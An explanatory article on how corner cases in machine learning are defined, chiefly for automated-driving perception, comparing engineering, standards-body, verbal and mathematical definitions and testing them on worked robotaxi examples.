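# Corner cases in machine learning: how they are defined, classified and reproduced

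## Where the term comes from and the concepts it depends on

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, and engineers call the result a model. A corner case is an input or situation on which such a system fails or is likely to fail. A typical one is a photograph of a person on the side of a van, which a pedestrian detector reports as a real person. Many corner cases are rare, and some are dangerous. The term comes from engineering, where its meaning is clearer, and machine learning researchers disagree about its exact definition.

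### Edges and corners in engineering

Engineers describe the conditions a device must handle as a list of parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum. An edge case puts one parameter at its extreme, and a corner case combines several extremes. A loudspeaker that distorts whenever the volume is at maximum has an edge case. A loudspeaker has a corner case if it plays cleanly at full volume and at full bass, and distorts only when both are at maximum in a very humid room. The terms come from geometry. If each parameter is an axis, the permitted conditions fill a box, and several extremes at once put the device in a corner of it. A box with n parameters has 2ⁿ corners, so the loudspeaker, with three parameters, has eight, and a device with twenty has just over a million.

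*Corner case* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values". The January 2020 version also required the combination to challenge the system's capabilities. BSI dropped that condition in June, so a corner case no longer has to be difficult for the system.

People who work on self-driving cars often call troublesome situations "edge cases". *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. Its example of a corner case is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, but the combination might be rare. If the car handles the combination without special design work, the situation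 is a corner case but not an edge case.

In ordinary software, testers can search for corner cases systematically because only a few conditions have to coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws in 109 medical-device cases, and that the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, no documented failure needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, concludes that testers can skip most combinations of all the settings and still cover every combination of a few. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 joint settings, but six well-chosen tests cover all four on-off combinations for every pair of switches.

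### What changes with a learned model

A camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of about 6.2 million numbers. None of these is a parameter in the loudspeaker's sense, because a pixel at maximum brightness may just be part of a white van. The things that matter on a road, such as a child, glare or standing water, appear as patterns spread over thousands of pixels. Nobody has a complete list of such patterns with a minimum and a maximum for each, so the six tests can't be built.

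The geometric idea of an edge also works poorly for high-dimensional data. The natural substitute for the engineer's box is the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training example. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often new data falls inside this hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. At 100 dimensions that is roughly eleven trillion, and an image from ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs, has 150,528 dimensions. Compressing ImageNet images with a trained network that turns each one into 512 numbers did not help much. With 10 of those numbers, 90 percent of the test images fell inside the hull, but with 30, only 1 percent did.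 By this measure, almost every image lies outside the hull, including many that models classify correctly.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that most test images lie inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, the stage just before its output. But he also found that closeness to the training examples is a better guide to accuracy than being inside the hull. The training data therefore remains the reference point. *A-Eye* (2022) translates the engineering phrase "outside the normal operating parameters" into "not part of the training data" for a learned model. The result can look odd to an engineer. Koopman, Kane and Black mention a light haze, which is unremarkable to a human driver and not extreme in any parameter, but can still make a car's perception fail.

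### Training data and what lies outside it

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and labels from which a model's training data came. If a company records only on sunny days, its training distribution is sunny streets. Another sunny street is in-distribution, and the same street in the rain is out-of-distribution. Koopman uses this example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* and adds a subtler one, in which the data include dry and wet roads. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as either.

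Out-of-distribution inputs can be common in the real world. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

Engineers also specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. A robotaxi service might limit itself to mapped city streets, speeds below 60 km/h and nothing worse than light rain. The training distribution may not match this domain, because it depends on what was recorded. The service may permit light rain, for example, but have hardly any rain in its training data.

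### Loss, probability and calibration

Training adjusts a model so as to make a number called the loss small. The loss measures how wrong an answer is; in the simplest version it is 0 for the right class and 1 for a wrong one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual scheme. The real target is the expected loss,

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

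where h is the model, x an input, y the correct answer and ℓ the loss, and where E stands for the average over everything the distribution could produce. Nobody can compute that average, so training uses the average over the recorded examples instead. Either average can look excellent and hide a corner case. A model that is wrong on one image in a thousand has an expected loss of 0.001, whether that one image shows a distant litter bin or a child in front of the car.

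Many models also return a predicted probability for each possible answer, say 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist". Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified with high confidence, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83 percent and the other as "stone wall" at 88 percent.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model returns 80 percent on a thousand images, it is right on about 800 of them. Two confident mistakes are therefore weak evidence about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 17 times in 100 when it returns 83 percent. Calibration is also established only for the kind of data it was checked on, so probabilities that were accurate on sunny streets may be badly off in fog.

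### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from randomness or noise in the data, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of 50 percent in both cases. They could find the word's meaning in a dictionary (it means "head"), but nothing they could look up would tell them how the coin will land. Similarly, a dark, grainy image causes aleatoric uncertainty in a model, while a type of vehicle missing from its training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

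Researchers usually add that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this depends on where the data come from. The proof uses a toy world with two places and one hidden coin. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The model has to predict the label in the other place, where the label is the side the coin landed on. Adding examples from the training location does not reduce the uncertainty, however many there are, but a single example from the other place removes it.

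Young also worked out a case with some label noise where a small share of the data does come from the second place. If that share is one in a million, the uncertainty hardly changes until the collector has about a million examples. Corner cases usually pose this problem, since a fleet can record a great deal of driving and still have almost no data on the situation that matters.

### Outlier, anomaly, novelty

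The terms "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" are often confused. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes them using an example in which the normal data are pictures of horses. An anomaly, such as a zebra, comes from a different distribution. An outlier is a real but improbable member of the normal data, perhaps a horse photographed from directly above. A novelty, such as a new breed of horse, comes from a new region of a normal class that changes over time.

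The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) draws much the same distinction and calls it one of the less disputed ones, though most of the reviews it covers call the definition of an outlier vague and dependent on the application. Many authors use the words interchangeably. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attribute the confusion to related research topics having developed in isolation. None of the three words implies that a model fails. If a model labels the horse from above correctly, the picture is an outlier but not a corner case.

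### When a person and a model disagree about what is hard

Most experiments on corner cases use one of two vision tasks. In object detection, the model outputs a box around each object, with a class and a score. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class such as road, sky, vegetation or person to every pixel, but it does not separate two people who overlap. Instance segmentation combines the two tasks by outlining each object individually, and *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (2024) uses this task.

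A person can easily spot a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge by noticing the head, hands and legs. But a segmentation model may label the shirt as hedge, and a detector may return no box for the pedestrian. Nothing in the scene is rare, and a human tester could easily leave it off a list of hard cases.

The green shirt is only an illustration, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that rates cars, tested a similar case. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing a dark or dimly lit road. In some trials the mannequin wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down in these trials. The Subaru Forester stopped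 in all but one trial of the whole study.

Kidd, quoted in Carrier Management (2025), says that moving strips help a human driver recognise a walking person quickly but "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. The study does not confirm this explanation, because it measured braking and did not examine the software. The Forester's record suggests that the strips defeat particular systems but that automatic braking in general can cope with them.

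Models also correctly answer some questions that people miss. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 models the same 960 questions about pictures. Gemini-3.8-Flash missed only 28 questions that people answered correctly when they knew the question in advance and had unlimited time to look. Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed. Eyesight may explain a good part of this. For the stronger models, three quarters of those questions came from three test sets, and some targets may have been too small to make out on the participants' screens.

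*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar result for videos of physical events. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was only 0.38, so human difficulty accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in model difficulty. A test team that relies on its own sense of what is hard will therefore miss some of the cases the model fails on.

### Why most of the research concerns driving

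Most research on corner cases comes from automated driving. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) calls machine learning the basis of such driving. A car on a public road has no control over what appears in front of it, and a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Koopman points out that a robotaxi company encounters more situations missing from its training data with every vehicle and city it adds. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) adds that reliable detection of corner cases could reduce accidents and so help the public accept the technology.

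Cars also record enormous amounts of video, so researchers have to select what to use. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector designed to warn the driving system during a drive that something unusual is happening, and to search the recordings afterwards for the few scenes worth storing and using for retraining.

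## Conceptual studies: definitions in words

On 11 May 2021, ARCADE, an EU-funded project on automated driving, held an online workshop on edge cases with 70 to 80 participants. One group looked at definitions of the term from dictionaries, an industry specification and elsewhere, and concluded that they were "diverse and not precise" (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*).

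The choice of definition affects how engineers work. Some speakers list possible edge cases in advance by analysing how a system could go wrong. Others regard new edge cases as unforeseeable by definition, so they monitor cars on the road to find them. The participants agreed that a shared library of edge cases would help everyone. But they pointed out that an edge case for one system may not be one for another, and that new training data alone can change which situations cause trouble. If so, the library can only list situations to try, and each developer has to find out which ones its own cars fail on.

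### Rare combinations of normal conditions

Koopman, Kane and Black treat a corner case, such as the icy road with a low sun, as a combination of normal conditions, and only some corner cases are also edge cases. This distinction helps with testing because a team can list the normal conditions, test combinations of them, and classify any combination that needs special design work as an edge case. This search will miss edge cases that are not combinations of listed conditions, such as a unique road sign or an unexpected kind of animal on a highway.

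Standards bodies make a similar distinction but define the terms differently. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes the German-American specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381, which defines a corner case as a rare and challenging combination of values that the system can handle individually. An edge case arises from the extreme values, or the mere presence, of one or more parameters. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) limits an edge case to a single rare value. A cloudburst on an exceptionally steep road is therefore an edge case in the German-American specification, if it challenges the car, but a corner case in the British vocabulary.

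Vater, Sonntag and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case and Corner Case*, widened the definition of an edge case to include novel situations as well as rare ones. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of e-scooters, which were new to every driving system when they first appeared but weren't necessarily rare. The review covers corner cases and edge cases together because researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

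Combinations of factors matter in ordinary accidents. Christian Neurohr of the German research institute OFFIS told the workshop about an analysis of more than 12,000 accidents, about 55 percent of which had four to seven contributing factors. But these were accidents with human drivers, and different combinations may cause an automated car to fail.

### Wrong behaviour

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) defines a corner case as any input that makes an AI function behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. This definition suits automated testing because it doesn't require knowing how often such inputs occur on the road. For example, a test program can change the contrast of a camera image and classify the image as a corner case if the car's steering angle changes.

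The drawback is that testers can't identify a corner case until they have run the model, and they need some way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. The result also applies only to the model they tested. Houben and colleagues note that some types of corner case are specific to one network architecture.

### Unpredictable and relevant objects

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. They leave out predictable situations, however unusual, because they expect the system to handle them. They also leave out unpredictable events that don't affect the driving task, such as an aircraft suddenly entering the camera image or a pedestrian behaving erratically far away. In their experiments, they treated only people and vehicles as relevant, so a crate in the road would not have counted as a corner case.

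Houben and colleagues summarise this definition as a detector's failure to find relevant objects in relevant locations, but that is a different condition. The system Bolte and colleagues propose predicts the next camera image and compares it with the real one. A pedestrian who suddenly jumps can therefore be a corner case even if the detector finds him. If he stands still and the detector misses him, the predicted and real images may match, and the system may not flag a corner case.

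### Novelty and gaps in the training data

Other authors start from what is new or unusual. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* adopts the definition by Bolte and colleagues, but names deviation from normal traffic as the common feature of corner cases. Its examples fit this feature better than they fit the definition. They include a tree that fell on the street in a storm, and a motorway entrance that poses no danger but was missing from the training data.

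*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines corner cases as data that either occur infrequently or show a critical situation. Datasets contain few or no examples of either kind.

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that lists of examples reflect what people find difficult and do not account for the data a given model was trained on. A pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car is dangerous, but the risk is well known, and the car mainly needs to drive more cautiously. They define a corner case as a new observation with a probability close to zero under the training data.

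Koopman took a similar view in 2026 but used the term "edge case". He applies it to anything with too few examples in the training data, even if it is common in the world. Data recorded only in summer, for example, will contain few heavy parkas. An edge case can also be a combination of familiar things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data may contain plenty of poles, people and stop signs but too few examples that show this difference.

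Researchers in active learning, the study of how to choose the most useful data to label, suggest another criterion. Because labelling is expensive, they want the examples from which the model would learn most. Houben and colleagues report that labelling the images a classifier is most uncertain about can improve it significantly. By this criterion, a corner case doesn't have to be rare.

### A combined description

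A 2024 review of the literature sorts the machine learning definitions into four groups:

- erroneous behaviour, as in the definition by Houben and colleagues;
- relevance to the task, where the review places Bolte and colleagues, though it says they would also fit the first group;
- anomaly and novelty;
- information gain, meaning how much the model could learn from the input.

The review then combines them into one description, in which a corner case is relevant to the task, the model's prediction for it is highly uncertain, and including more such cases in training should improve the model's overall performance. If a case stops meeting even one of these conditions, it becomes a common sample. The review excludes rare combinations of input parameters because it considers them a matter for hardware and software testing.

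The requirement that more data should help excludes some dangerous inputs. If low sun has turned part of an image completely white, the image contains no trace of a pedestrian there, and thousands of similar images won't teach a model to find her. Bogdoll and colleagues still treat glare as a corner case, and suggest that the car rely more on its radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The label is useful here even though retraining the camera model may achieve little.

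### The counterpart in ISO 21448

The safety standard ISO 21448 deals with a closely related problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing edge cases*, contrasts it with ISO 26262, which concerns the integrity of a vehicle's components and so applies to a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers the danger that remains when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when an intact camera feeds a detector that can't cope with haze.

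The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into safe and unsafe. ARCADE's *Views on definitions of edge cases* (2021) states that the aims are to enlarge the known safe area and shrink both unsafe areas. For example, if nobody has noticed that haze blinds the detector, driving in haze is an unknown unsafe scenario. It becomes known and unsafe when a test driver discovers the problem, and known and safe once the problem is fixed.

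The standard calls a condition that can set off hazardous behaviour a "triggering condition", and Rahmani and colleagues regard edge cases as examples. The workshop participants used "edge case" more broadly. ARCADE's *Wrap-up Workshop on edge cases* (2021) mentions cars that stop performing the driving task, which is a failure even if nobody is in danger.

### Five inputs, eight verdicts

Suppose a car's vision model learned from clear-weather recordings with many traffic jams, but with almost no haze, aircraft or pictures of people on vehicles. The car then encounters five inputs:

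- a rush-hour traffic jam, which it handles well;
- an aircraft in the sky, which the model labels as a building, with no effect on the driving;
- a light haze, in which the detector overlooks a pedestrian ahead;
- a person printed on the side of a van, for whom the car brakes hard;
- an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to make a model fail. In this one, the detector overlooks a pedestrian.

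| Definition | Traffic jam | Aircraft | Light haze | Printed person | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of normal conditions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Causes wrong or unexpected behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpredictable relevant object in a relevant location | No | No | Depends | No | Depends |
| Novel or anomalous input | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
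| Input the model would learn most from | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under-represented in training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combined description of 2024 | No | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Triggering condition in ISO 21448 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

None of the five is a rare combination of normal conditions, so a team that tested only such combinations would probably miss all four of the model's mistakes. Koopman, Kane and Black take haze seriously but class it as an edge case.

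*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* lists a traffic jam as a "collective anomaly", meaning familiar objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt and colleagues disagree that a jam is an anomaly. They point out that BMW and Daimler have cars that can take over the driving, but only in traffic jams. A model for such a car should have seen more jams than anything else.

Under the definition by Houben and colleagues, the aircraft's wrong label is a corner case even though the aircraft makes no difference to the driving. Adding relevance to the definition would save developers from spending time on such cases. But somebody has to decide what is relevant, and Schmidt and colleagues criticise relevance weights as ambiguous.

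Whether the haze and the adversarial example are corner cases under the definition by Bolte and colleagues depends on what "cannot predict" means. A car that doesn't see a pedestrian can't predict where she will walk, so both inputs qualify under a literal reading. But a system that compares predicted and real camera images may detect neither, because haze can build up gradually and an adversarial change can be tiny.

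The combined description depends on what "uncertain" means. If it means that the model reports low confidence, the description excludes the most confident mistakes, such as when a detector classifies the printed person as real with high confidence. If it means that the model has not learned enough to handle the input reliably, the haze, the printed person and the adversarial example can all qualify, but the developer can't read this kind of uncertainty directly from the model's output.

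### Are adversarial examples corner cases?

An adversarial example is an input on which a model fails, so it meets the definition by Houben and colleagues. Yet their survey suggests that resistance to such attacks may be more a security issue than a safety issue, and treats resistance to weather changes and image noise as highly relevant to safety. The 2024 review lists adversarial samples as a type of corner case, but later says that a deliberate attack might not count as a classic one.

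*Corner case data description and detection* (2021) defines corner cases more broadly than either. Its definition covers inputs that the model gets wrong and inputs that it gets right but would get wrong after a small change. This helps find fragile answers, but it can include too much. Houben and colleagues describe attacks in which a single alteration fools a model on a whole set of images. If the alteration is small enough, every image in that set counts as a corner case, including ordinary ones.

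It is reasonable to count adversarial examples as corner cases, since a pedestrian whom the detector overlooks is in danger whether the cause is haze or an attacker. But developers should keep them in a separate category. Estimating how often haze occurs helps developers assess the risk from it, whereas an attacker can choose the time and place. Koopman, Kane and Black also mention coordinated attacks on security vulnerabilities, which could affect many cars in a fleet at once.

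### Does a corner case have to be rare?

Many people in the industry use the term for rare events. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* describes a car that cuts in behind a flat-bed truck carrying a backwards-facing car. The camera system mistakes this cargo for an oncoming vehicle, and the emergency brake is about to engage. Arsen Sagoian, a project manager at Porsche Engineering, calls this a "classic corner case" because it occurs rarely.

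Koopman, Kane and Black give a reason for thinking of corner cases as rare. Engineers will find a difficult combination during normal design work if it occurs frequently, so the combinations that remain are mostly rare. Without the rarity condition, "corner case" can mean little more than "error". If a poor detector misses every tenth pedestrian in broad daylight, for example, each miss is a corner case in the sense used by Houben and colleagues.

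Houben and colleagues note that rarity is arguably not what characterises a corner case, although rare inputs may well be challenging. It is also unclear how rare an input must be to count. The workshop slides give the example of a snowstorm that makes driving in Finland extremely difficult for eight hours a year. That is 0.09 percent of the time, but a thousand cars driving around the clock would together spend 8,000 hours a year in it. By comparison, the slides put fatal accidents at one in a few million hours. Koopman, Kane and Black accept that rarity is relative and use "rare" for events that a full fleet will still meet often enough to cause problems.

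By 2026 Koopman no longer required a situation to be rare in the world, only that the training data contain too little of it. This seems right for safety, because a common situation that the model can't handle will cause more failures than a rare one. Rarity is still a useful guide to where undiscovered failures may be. The poor detector's daylight misses do need fixing, but probably with a better model rather than a search for special cases. Developers can make that distinction by recording how often each failure occurs.

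### Does a case stop being a corner case once it is fixed?

Koopman, Kane and Black hold that an edge case stops being one, by definition, once engineers have identified and handled it. Similarly, Schmidt and colleagues hold that fog is no longer a corner case once developers add images of it to the training set. On this view, the term should refer to problems that still need work.

BSI's definition gives the opposite answer, because a rare combination remains a corner case even if every car handles it perfectly. This makes a shared library easier to maintain, because entries don't have to change whenever a company updates its software.

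There is also a practical reason to keep fixed cases on the list, since a fix may not work or may not last. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so passing a test before an update is weak evidence about the car afterwards. Koopman cites a news report about Waymo's robotaxis and school buses as an example of retraining that didn't solve the problem.

This is a problem for the definition by Schmidt and colleagues, because adding examples to the training data may not fix the failure. If a model trains on hazy images and still misses pedestrians in haze, those images no longer count as corner cases under their definition. They still count under the definition by Houben and colleagues, and a safety engineer would surely also call them corner cases.

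Most of the dispute goes away if developers attach the label to a specific model version. Haze can be a corner case for the version released in March but not for the one released in June, while the test with hazy images stays in the library for both. ISO 21448 similarly keeps a scenario on record when it moves from known unsafe to known safe.

### Does a mistake prove a corner case?

Koopman also makes the stronger claim that if an automated vehicle makes a mistake and no equipment is defective, "it has by definition encountered an edge case", meaning something it had too little training on. The obvious objection is that this is circular. The lack of training is inferred from the mistake it is supposed to explain, so no accident could show the claim to be wrong.

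Koopman expects some people to disagree, and replies that their objections are really about whether the training can be improved. This doesn't answer the charge of circularity. The rest of his article contains a better answer, because he also defines edge cases by what is missing from the training data, which a company can check before anything goes wrong. If it has no recordings of rain, rain is an edge case even if none of its cars has yet made a mistake in the rain.

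This independent check makes the claim testable, but the claim is probably false as a general rule. A model can fail on a dark, grainy image because the image contains too little information, however many similar images it trained on. Koopman himself describes a robotaxi that asks a remote assistant about the colour of a traffic light, gets the wrong answer and accelerates into a red light. In 2019 Koopman, Kane and Black attributed edge cases to defects in requirements, design or implementation, which need not involve training data. If Koopman broadened "too little training" to cover all of these, the claim would be circular again.

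Still, Koopman has a good reason for wanting such a rule. He complains that companies and their supporters call an embarrassing incident an "edge case" to suggest that it hardly matters. If every mistake counts as an edge case, companies can no longer excuse a mistake by calling it one.

The definition by Houben and colleagues achieves this without the claim about causes. It also counts every wrong output as a corner case, but only as a label. To blame a gap in the training data, investigators would have to show from the data that the gap exists, and ideally that filling it removes the failure.

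## Theory: definitions in mathematics

Verbal definitions rely on words such as "relevant", "uncertain" and "under-represented", and people can reasonably disagree about whether these fit a given input. Some researchers have therefore written their definitions as formulas. An invented example shows how much the formulas differ.

Suppose a robotaxi's model looks at a camera image and answers either "obstacle" or "clear lane". It returns p, its probability that there is an obstacle, and gives the more probable answer. Each image also has a weight for how much a correct answer matters. The robotaxi encounters:

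- an ordinary car ahead (p = 0.98, weight 5);
- a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge (p = 0.6, weight 5);
- a blur 150 metres away (p = 0.5, weight 0.2);
- an overturned trailer of a type missing from the training data (p = 0.01, weight 5).

The model is right about the car and the pedestrian, and its answer for the blur could be right or wrong. Its only clear mistake is the one about the trailer, which is dangerous because the robotaxi would keep driving.

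### Weighted loss above a threshold

Heidecker and colleagues (2024), whose review combined the verbal definitions into one description, also turned that description into a formula. To judge a single input x, they take the expected loss but average only over the answers that could be correct for it:

L(ŷ, x) = Σ ℓ(ŷ, y) · p(y|x),

where ŷ is the answer given, p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x, and the sum runs over every possible y. With the simple 0-or-1 loss as ℓ, the answer "obstacle" has an expected loss of 1 − p, and "clear lane" has an expected loss of p. The better answer has the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

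The next step is to multiply each loss by a weight w(x, y, c). It can depend on the input, the correct answer and the context c of the task, such as the distance to an object. An input is a corner case if even the best answer has a weighted loss above a threshold τ:

min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · p(y|x) > τ.

The published formula has "arg min" instead of "min", which must be a slip. The arg min is the best answer itself, such as "obstacle", and an answer can't be greater than a number.

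If the weight is the same for both kinds of mistake, the weighted loss is w · min(p, 1 − p). This gives 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 for the car, 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 for the pedestrian, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the blur and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the trailer. With a threshold of 1, only the pedestrian is a corner case.

The formula gives the blur a sensible score, since the model's uncertainty is very high but the answer hardly matters. However, the trailer gets the lowest score of the four.

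### Confident errors

Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to include the trailer also includes the other three images. Raising the weight doesn't help either, because the trailer needs a weight above 100 to pass a threshold of 1, and at that weight the ordinary car scores more than 2. An image of a truly empty lane with p = 0.01 and a weight of 5 scores 0.05, the same as the trailer.

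Heidecker and colleagues found a related problem in their toy example, which has two classes of points. The expected loss was high near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other, but low for some points further away, which they consider the important ones. They rely on the weight to pick out such points. This can work if something in the context marks them as important, but a blocked lane and an empty lane directly ahead are equally important to get right.

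If the images are labelled, the loss can be defined as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The scores of the other three images stay the same, but the trailer's rises 99-fold, to 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, because the earlier calculation used the model's own probability to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. On the road there are no labels, so this formula can only find mistakes when the model's output is somewhat uncertain.

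In testing, where labels exist, Heidecker and colleagues treat relevant samples with a high loss as corner cases. In *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases*, Rajamani uses a simpler rule for medical images and counts any image that the model segments wrongly. That rule would include the trailer but not the pedestrian.

### How much calibration helps

With a weight of 5 and a threshold of 1, the formula selects images with p between 0.2 and 0.8. An overconfident model might return 0.9 for the pedestrian instead of 0.6, which would lower the score from 2.0 to 0.5 and remove the pedestrian from the list. Heidecker and colleagues therefore stress calibration. One method they mention is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number T.

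In a task with two answers, setting T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. The model's odds for the car fall from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, which raises its score to 0.63. The odds against an obstacle in the trailer image fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which gives a score of 0.46. The trailer's score stays below the car's at every temperature, because changing T never changes which of two answers the model gives with more confidence.

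Even perfect calibration would not solve this problem. If a perfectly calibrated model returns 0.01 on 10,000 images, about 100 of the images contain an obstacle. The weighted losses add up correctly, since 10,000 × 0.05 and 100 × 5 are both 500, but every image has the same score, so the scores can't be used to pick out the 100 dangerous ones. Calibration also doesn't carry over to new kinds of data, as Heidecker and colleagues acknowledge.

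### True probabilities and the model's estimates

So far p has been the model's own estimate. In the formal definition, p(y|x) is the true probability, and the trained model doesn't appear in the formula. The best answer comes from the "pointwise Bayes predictor", an ideal predictor that uses the true probabilities to pick the answer with the lowest expected loss.

Read literally, the definition selects none of the four images. If the images of the car, the pedestrian and the trailer are clear enough to show that an obstacle is present, the true probability of an obstacle is 1 for each, and the ideal predictor's loss is 0. For the image of the blur, the true probability may be about one half, but the weighted loss is only 0.10.

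*From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) splits the expected loss of a model h on an input x into two parts:

R(h|x) = R_Bayes(x) + [R(h|x) − R_Bayes(x)].

The Bayes risk, R_Bayes(x), is the ideal predictor's expected loss. It measures aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't depend on the model. The part in square brackets is the excess risk, which measures epistemic uncertainty. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) makes the same split and notes that a better model can reduce the excess risk but not the Bayes risk.

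The definition is flawed because Heidecker and colleagues want corner cases to be inputs from which the model could learn. Their formula keeps the part of the loss that no model can reduce and leaves out the part that training can reduce. In practice, they replace the true probability with a model's estimate. The result then also reflects the model's lack of knowledge, but mixes it with noise in the data.

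An obvious repair is to put the excess risk into the formula:

w · [R(h|x) − R_Bayes(x)] > τ.

With the loss used for the labelled images and the true probabilities assumed above, the car scores 0.10, the pedestrian 2.0, the blur 0 and the trailer 4.95. The formula now selects the pedestrian and the trailer, which seems right. But nobody knows the true probabilities outside an invented example. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) averages over the possibilities that remain plausible given the training data. This helps with the trailer only if some of those possibilities treat it as an obstacle. If they all give it a probability near 0.01, its estimated excess risk is also close to zero.

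Scoring inputs by excess risk also removes some that a safety engineer would want to keep, such as glare that hides the lane directly ahead. If the true probability and the model's estimate are both 0.5 and the weight is 5, the original formula gives a score of 2.5, but the excess risk is 0. Excess risk is therefore suitable for choosing training data, but the total expected loss is a better guide to when the robotaxi should slow down.

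The Bayes risk is also irreducible only for a fixed amount of information. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* separates out the part caused by ambiguity in a request, which a clarification would reduce. For a robotaxi, the next camera image or a radar reading could reduce the risk in the same way.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) report in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that some researchers question whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meaningful, while others defend it and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

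### Near-zero density under the training data

Schmidt and colleagues use neither a loss nor a weight. In their notation a sensor S turns a real scene into an observation x, such as a camera image, and the training set D consists of observations with their labels y. A new observation x̃ with the label ỹ is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x̃, ỹ) ≈ 0,

where P_D is the distribution of the training data.

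The step from this to the two types of corner case uses the probability of the observation with any label, P_X(x̃), and the probability of the label with any observation, P_Y(ỹ). A pair can't be more probable than either of its members, so its probability is near zero whenever either of these is.

- In a semantic corner case, P_Y(ỹ) ≈ 0. The density is also close to zero for part of the image, but positive for the image as a whole. An example is a bear on an otherwise familiar street.
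- In a covariate corner case, P_X(x̃) ≈ 0 but P_Y(ỹ) > 0. An example is a familiar street in fog, if the training data contain no fog.

A bear in fog is both. If only the trailer has near-zero density among the four images, the trailer is a corner case under this definition and the pedestrian is not. The definition doesn't depend on the model's output, so the trailer would still be a corner case if the model had returned 0.99 and the robotaxi had stopped.

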